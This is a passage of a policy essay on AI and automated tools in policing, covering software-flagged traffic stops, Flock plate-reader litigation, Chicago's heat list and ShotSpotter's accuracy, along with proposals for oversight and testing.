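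Synthetic suspicion is his term for cases in which AI creates the justification for a police action, in place of evidence, investigation and human review. He wants policymakers to act before this becomes normal. The term covers different things, since a false face match concerns a crime that somebody committed, while a driving pattern may not correspond to any crime. It fits driving patterns best. There the software does what McFadden did at the store window and flags innocent-looking conduct as suspicious, but it can't testify about what it detected.

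This kind of detection is especially prone to error when the crime is rare. Suppose that 100 of every million cars on a road carry drugs, and that a program flags 90 of those 100 while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. These figures are invented and are generous to the program. It would flag about 10,000 innocent drivers, and police would find drugs in fewer than one in a hundred stops.

Courts have had little chance to consider suspicion generated by software, because police can keep the software out of the case. When it flags a car, an officer can follow the car until the driver commits a minor traffic offense, then use that offense as a lawful pretext for the stop. Laperruque calls this practice parallel construction and says the real reasons for these stops emerged only through drivers' inquiries and court proceedings. He also quotes a Chicago police training slide on facial recognition: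 "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." Joh predicted how judges would respond to automated suspicion but did not consider that they might never learn the software was used.

### Collecting the data and acting on it

The best-known litigation over plate readers is instead about whether police conduct a search when they collect or look up a car's movements. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found that federal courts had generally said no, although some judges warned that AI might eventually change the answer.

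That agreement has since broken down. In June the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about Google location data. Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, a lecture by the Fourth Amendment scholar Orin Kerr released on November 19, describes what followed. An Oklahoma officer had entered a California plate into the national database of Flock, a camera company, and retrieved about 50 records of the car's movements. A federal district court held that this was a search requiring a warrant. Another court had just held that using Flock cameras was not a search, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had heard argument in a further case. Kerr expects courts to move toward one extreme or the other because any compromise is hard to apply. For example, if the answer depended on how many cameras a town had, police could stay just under the limit.

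Deciding whether looking up the records is a search would not settle whether a flag justifies a stop. Even if the lookup is lawful, either because it is not a search or because the police have a warrant, the pattern that software finds in the records may still be too weak a reason to pull someone over.

### What would settle whether a flag justifies a stop

A clear ruling would need a case in which the government admitted that it stopped someone based only on the software's output, with no traffic offense, tip or suspicious behavior. The court would then have to decide whether output that no one can explain counts as specific facts, and it should also decide whether the officer must understand the reasons for the flag. In an Oregon case that Laperruque describes, an immigration officer testified that a raid followed a lead from Palantir software and that he did not know what data the recommendation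 was based on. *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* proposes that judges give substantial weight to whether a human is in the loop and whether civilians oversee the program. Vagle's argument would support also requiring that the human has sometimes rejected the software's recommendations.

The most useful number would be the share of flagged people who turn out to be doing what the software suspects. Justice Kagan noted in her *Glover* concurrence that governments often keep "hit rates" for stops and that defendants could use them. A vendor's figure for how many offenders its program catches is no substitute for that share, as the drug example shows. A court would need the share for all flags, including those that turned up nothing, and would still have to decide how high it must be.

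For driving patterns, the Border Patrol could gather much of this evidence at its permanent highway checkpoints, where the Supreme Court has since 1976 allowed agents to stop cars briefly without individualized suspicion. The software would rate every car, but agents would not see the ratings. Researchers could then compare what agents found in flagged and unflagged cars. The test would be imperfect, because agents would miss some smugglers and the data would exclude drivers who avoid checkpoints, but it would at least measure the software on cars stopped regardless of their ratings.

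## Who bears the errors and who answers for them

A judge usually reviews a stop only if the police found something and prosecutors brought charges. Most people the police stop by mistake go home, and no court examines what happened. Joh's third question concerns these people above all. In 2018, Joh expected automated decisions to arrive first in the most heavily policed neighborhoods, and she worried that residents would be unable to learn what the decisions were based on.

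Joh took her principle of algorithmic accountability from a January 2017 statement by the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals. Under this principle, institutions must answer even for algorithms they can't explain, so a police department can't excuse a wrongful stop by saying that its software is too complicated. The sentence Joh quotes holds the user of an algorithm responsible, which in policing is the department, and doesn't mention the vendor. It also doesn't specify who should enforce this responsibility or what a person harmed by an error should receive.

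### The end of the heat list

One of the essay's examples, Chicago's "heat list" of people considered likely to be involved in violence, has since ended. *Reckless Automation in Policing* (Joh, 2022) recounts its history. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model behind it, and the police began using it in 2012. The model estimated how likely a person was to become a "party to violence", meaning either a shooter or a victim, within 18 months. An officer therefore couldn't tell from a high score whether someone posed a threat or needed protection. The researchers scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years. By 2018 nearly 400,000 people had a score, including a majority of the city's Black men in their twenties.

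The police used the scores to choose people for home visits. Usually a senior officer, a social worker and someone from the community delivered a letter that described the person's criminal record and warned them about the future. Officially the visits were meant to connect people with social services, but Joh suspects that many offered little beyond the warning. In 2020 the city's inspector general found the scores unreliable and objected that they counted arrests that had never led to a conviction. Some people may also have faced harsher charges the next time the police arrested them because of a high score.

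The department had already shut the program down in November 2019, so these findings came too late to prevent any visits. Ending a faulty program is one form of accountability, but it doesn't help people who have already faced harsher charges because of it, and Joh reports no remedy for them.

### From a loud bang to a patrol car

ShotSpotter, the gunshot detection system, left a much fuller record in Chicago because city dispatchers gave every alert its own number. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes how the system produced an alert. When several sensors picked up a bang, software located the source from the times and angles at which the sound reached them. Sound takes about a second to travel 340 meters, so the difference in arrival time between two sensors narrows the source to a curve on the map, and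 further sensors narrow it to a small area.

An algorithm judged whether the noise resembled gunfire. An employee at the vendor's review center provided the human check on that judgment by listening to the recording and deciding whether to alert the police. The alert appeared on officers' phones and in police analysis centers, whose staff passed it to dispatchers. The dispatchers sent a patrol car with the priority of a gun crime in progress.

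Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract in 2018, relying on a competition that Louisville, Kentucky, had held instead of holding its own. The sensors covered 12 police districts. Lawyers at the MacArthur Justice Center found that these were the 12 with the highest proportion of Black and Latino residents, which fits Joh's prediction about where automation would arrive first. The districts were also in the parts of the city where most shootings occur, so their residents stood to gain most if the system worked.

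### What the Inspector General counted

The Chicago Office of Inspector General examined all 50,176 alerts that led to a dispatch between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers reported evidence of a likely gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome, the figure is 10.9 percent. The office then matched the alert numbers with the reports officers must file after investigatory stops. At least one documented stop followed 1,056 alerts, or 2.1 percent, and officers stopped 1,740 people in all. They patted someone down after 825 of these alerts and recovered a gun after 152.

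The 91 percent figure does not show how many alerts were false, because a shooter may drive away and leave no witness and no shell casing that officers can find in the dark. The number of stops is also a minimum, because the records were poor. In about 80 percent of the matched reports, officers had written only the last five digits of a ten-digit number, and other reports had no matching number.

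The company that makes ShotSpotter, now called SoundThinking, pointed to these gaps in its response. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that the inspector general's office audited how the police used the tool, not how well the tool works, and relied on incomplete data. Both points are correct, and the office itself wrote that a well-informed verdict might not be possible. But the office also concluded that the available data did not clearly demonstrate the system's value. Chicago had extended the contract in December 2020 without records good enough to tell whether it was worth the money.

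### The case for the system

The company claims that ShotSpotter is 97 percent accurate and says that an independent audit, using feedback from more than 120 customers, confirmed this. Joh (2022), in *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, replies that the company has offered no independent studies to support the figure, and cites an employee's testimony that it came from the sales and marketing department, not the engineers. Customer feedback is also a weak test of accuracy, because an officer who finds nothing at the scene usually can't tell a false alarm from a real shot that left no trace, and so has little reason to report an error.

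Speed is a better argument for the police, because many people who hear gunfire don't call 911. Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac estimated in 2016 that only 12.4 percent of shooting incidents in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call. But they counted the incidents with ShotSpotter data, so any false alerts would make residents look less willing to call than they are.

On one Sunday in August 2026, two people were shot in parts of Chicago that no longer had working sensors. Hecke (2026), in *17-minute search for shooting victim renews questions about mayor's ShotSpotter decision*, reports that one victim's 911 call disconnected and that help apparently took 17 minutes to arrive. In the other case, officers heard the shots but still needed about five minutes to find the man. A precise location might have helped both victims. The Inspector General's figures can't establish how often such delays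 happen, because they measure evidence of crime rather than the time it takes to reach the wounded.

Research on crime itself is less favorable. A study of 68 large counties between 1999 and 2016 found that gunshot sensors had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. Joh quotes this finding from the Inspector General's report as if it were about Chicago, but the report only summarizes the county study as background. In St. Louis, police responses to reported gunfire rose by about 80 percent after the city installed sensors, while crime did not fall significantly. Calls from residents about gunfire dropped by about 30 percent. If people stop calling because they expect the sensors to report gunfire, a city that later removes the sensors may be worse off for a while than if it had never installed them.

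### Old alerts as a reason to stop someone

Joh stresses a finding that came from a small part of the Inspector General's work. The office found 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but matched no alert number. It read 72 of them, one from each of the 12 districts in each of six quarters. Thirteen concerned a particular alert that officers had filed under another number. In ten others, officers gave the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for a stop or a frisk. Only one of those ten led to an arrest.

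In one report, a pedestrian raised his middle finger at passing officers and shouted obscenities. The officers noticed something heavy in his sweatshirt pocket and wrote that "many Shot Spotter alerts and gang activity" nearby made them think it might be a gun. They frisked him and found no weapon. In the case that ended in an arrest, officers cited several alerts and a gang conflict, and the man they chased dropped a loaded gun as he climbed a fence.

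Joh explains these reports with the substitution myth, the mistaken belief that a machine can take over a human task without changing the rest of the work. The term comes from research on workplace automation, including in aircraft cockpits. Autopilots took over some of the pilot's tasks, as designers expected, but they also created new tasks, and pilots ignored some functions they didn't understand. ShotSpotter likewise stood in for a resident who hears a shot and calls 911, but it also gave officers a new way to describe a neighborhood as dangerous.

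This complicates the 2018 essay's account, in which software gradually takes over the forming of suspicion. In Chicago the software located noises, and officers used their vague memory of its past alerts to support their own suspicions. No directive specified how many alerts made a place suspicious, or over what period. Officers kept their discretion but exercised it in a new way, which is harder to challenge because their suspicions sound as if they are based on data.

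Ten reports are too few to show how common the practice was. At the same rate, all 1,366 reports would include about 190 such stops over 17 months, but the true number could easily be half that or much higher. The reports also don't show that the officers would have acted differently without ShotSpotter. In each of the three reports that the Inspector General printed in full, officers also gave other reasons, and before ShotSpotter they might have written "high-crime area" instead. Joh acknowledges that the two justifications are similar and notes that courts accept "high-crime area" with little proof. She has good evidence of how officers justified stops, but her claim that the technology changed their behavior needs a comparison that neither she nor the Inspector General made.

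Joh expects the same habit in other cities and with other tools, so that an officer might justify a frisk by citing "multiple predictive alerts". She also sees an advantage in recognizing this habit as ordinary police discretion, which lawmakers and judges have tried to restrain for sixty years. A department could forbid officers to cite past alerts unless they give the number, dates and distance, and nobody would need to understand the algorithm to enforce that rule.

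### The case against Michael Williams

Michael Williams was driving an acquaintance on Chicago's South Side on May 31, 2020, when, by his account, someone in another car shot at him. The bullet hit his passenger, who died two days later. Prosecutors argued that Williams had fired the shot. As Joh recounts from an Associated Press investigation, they relied mainly on a ShotSpotter alert for the intersection and a video of Williams running a red light. Pretrial evidence showed that the algorithm had classified the noise as a firework, with 98 percent confidence, and that a ShotSpotter employee had relabeled it as a gunshot. A judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence after Williams had spent eleven months in jail. The company sharply disputed the Associated Press's account.

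The employee may well have been right to overrule the algorithm, since a bullet did kill the passenger. But the case was still weak, because even a correct alert can only place a shot at an intersection. It can't show whether the gun was inside or outside the car, which was the fact the prosecution needed most.

The relabeling still matters because a defendant can challenge it only if he knows about it. Joh also cites a company engineer's 2016 testimony in a New York case that analysts had reclassified sounds as gunshots at the request of police customers, and that this "happens all the time". In this case, the reviewer replaced a label that helped the defendant with one that helped the prosecution, although advocates of human review usually expect it to protect people from software errors.

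### Chicago turns the sensors off and reconsiders

Mayor Brandon Johnson ended Chicago's use of ShotSpotter in September 2024, fulfilling a campaign promise. According to Hecke (2026), in *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology*, he complained that the city had spent $100 million on "walkie-talkies on a stick". WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports that homicides fell the next year by about 29 percent citywide and by about 32 percent in the neighborhoods that had had sensors. Removing the system caused no visible rise in killings. But so many things affect homicide that these figures can't rule out a modest benefit from the system, and they don't show how long the wounded waited for help.

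Chicago asked nine companies, including SoundThinking, for proposals to replace ShotSpotter. In October 2026 its chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, announced a trial in six South and West Side districts, all formerly covered by ShotSpotter, and promised to evaluate the vendors' claims independently. Aldermen objected, and in November she halted the single-firm plan to test products from several companies instead. In a non-binding referendum on November 3, nearly 72 percent of voters supported restarting gunshot detection. On November 18 the City Council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, according to Lum (2026), in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*.

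In a survey of 1,108 adults that September, 69 percent thought a gunshot detection system would probably speed up the police response, and 52 percent thought it would probably increase unjustified arrests (WTTW News, *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). Black and Latino respondents, and people on the South, West and Southwest Sides, were more supportive and less worried than white respondents and people on the North and Northwest Sides.

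Joh notes that residents of heavily policed neighborhoods in Chicago have complained of too much policing and too little at the same time, which makes it hard to treat automation there as simply a burden. Residents may want a faster response to a shooting and still object to a frisk that an officer justifies with last month's alerts. A referendum on whether to restart the system doesn't let them vote on these uses separately.

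### Officer, department and vendor

Joh argued in a 2017 article that the essay cites, *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing*, that vendors influence police tactics. "Automated Policing" uses ShotSpotter to show how they also control what outsiders can learn. Cities subscribe to the service, and under many contracts the company owns the data. The company also claims that the data are trade secrets, and a California court accepted this claim in a criminal case. The company and some cities have argued that the contracts keep the data out of public records.

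These arrangements undermine the principle Joh took from the Association for Computing Machinery. That principle holds the department responsible, but the vendor has the recordings and knows how its staff changed the labels. A department can answer for where it puts the sensors and what officers may do after an alert, but to answer for the accuracy of the alerts, it must insist on access to that evidence before signing the contract. Trade secrecy may justify keeping the source code from competitors, but it is a much weaker reason to hide how often the system is wrong.

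In *Reckless Automation in Policing*, Joh proposes to start with the people affected and treat new police technology as an experiment on them. She borrows from the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote after the Tuskegee study was exposed. In that study, federal researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The report's principles require respect for persons, an effort to increase benefits and reduce harm, and justice in who bears the burdens. In medical research, this means informed consent, an assessment of risks and benefits, and a fair selection of subjects. The Los Angeles police had already used medical language, calling the time officers spent in a predicted hot spot "dosage".

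Joh compares policing to medical research but doesn't claim that hospital-style review boards should approve it. Consent is the hardest of the three research requirements to apply to policing. Residents can't opt out of a microphone on a lamppost the way a patient can decline a trial, and Joh doesn't specify who could consent for a neighborhood. Chicago's referendum is a poor substitute because it counted voters in areas that would never have the sensors. The other two requirements are easier to apply, since a city can estimate the harm before it buys a system and explain why it chose particular districts.

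Her word "reckless" is harder to defend. She uses it in the criminal-law sense of consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so the charge depends on what officials knew. Her account of the heat list shows a harmful program and weak oversight, but it doesn't establish that anyone in charge recognized the danger and went ahead anyway. Calling these programs experiments may also be too generous. A proper experiment has a comparison group and a way to record results, and Chicago's records were too poor to show whether ShotSpotter was worth keeping.

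### Tests that Chicago could run

Before signing a new contract, the city could have testers fire blanks and set off fireworks at times and places unknown to the vendors, then publish how many shots each system missed and how many fireworks it reported as gunfire. Such tests are feasible. In a federally funded field trial in Redwood City, California, whose final report is dated 1999, ShotSpotter detected nearly 80 percent of test shots. The contract could also require the vendor to keep the algorithm's original label, every later change and the name of whoever requested it, and to give that history to any defendant whose case involves an alert.

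Officers could be required to enter the full alert number whenever an alert contributes to a stop. The department could then publish, for each district, how many people officers stopped and frisked after alerts, how many of them had a gun, and how quickly officers reached people who had been shot. By 2021, more than a dozen American jurisdictions had passed surveillance oversight laws, some of which require notice and regular reports from the police. Residents would learn far more from such reports if they included the stops that found nothing.

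Chicago can already investigate whether ShotSpotter changed how officers behave. Its police filed stop reports before and after the city stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, in districts with sensors and districts without them. If frisks fell more in the districts that lost their sensors, after allowing for the decline in violence, that would support Joh's claim. If officers frisked just as many people but wrote "high-crime area" instead of "ShotSpotter", the technology had mostly changed the reason they recorded for frisks they would have made anyway.
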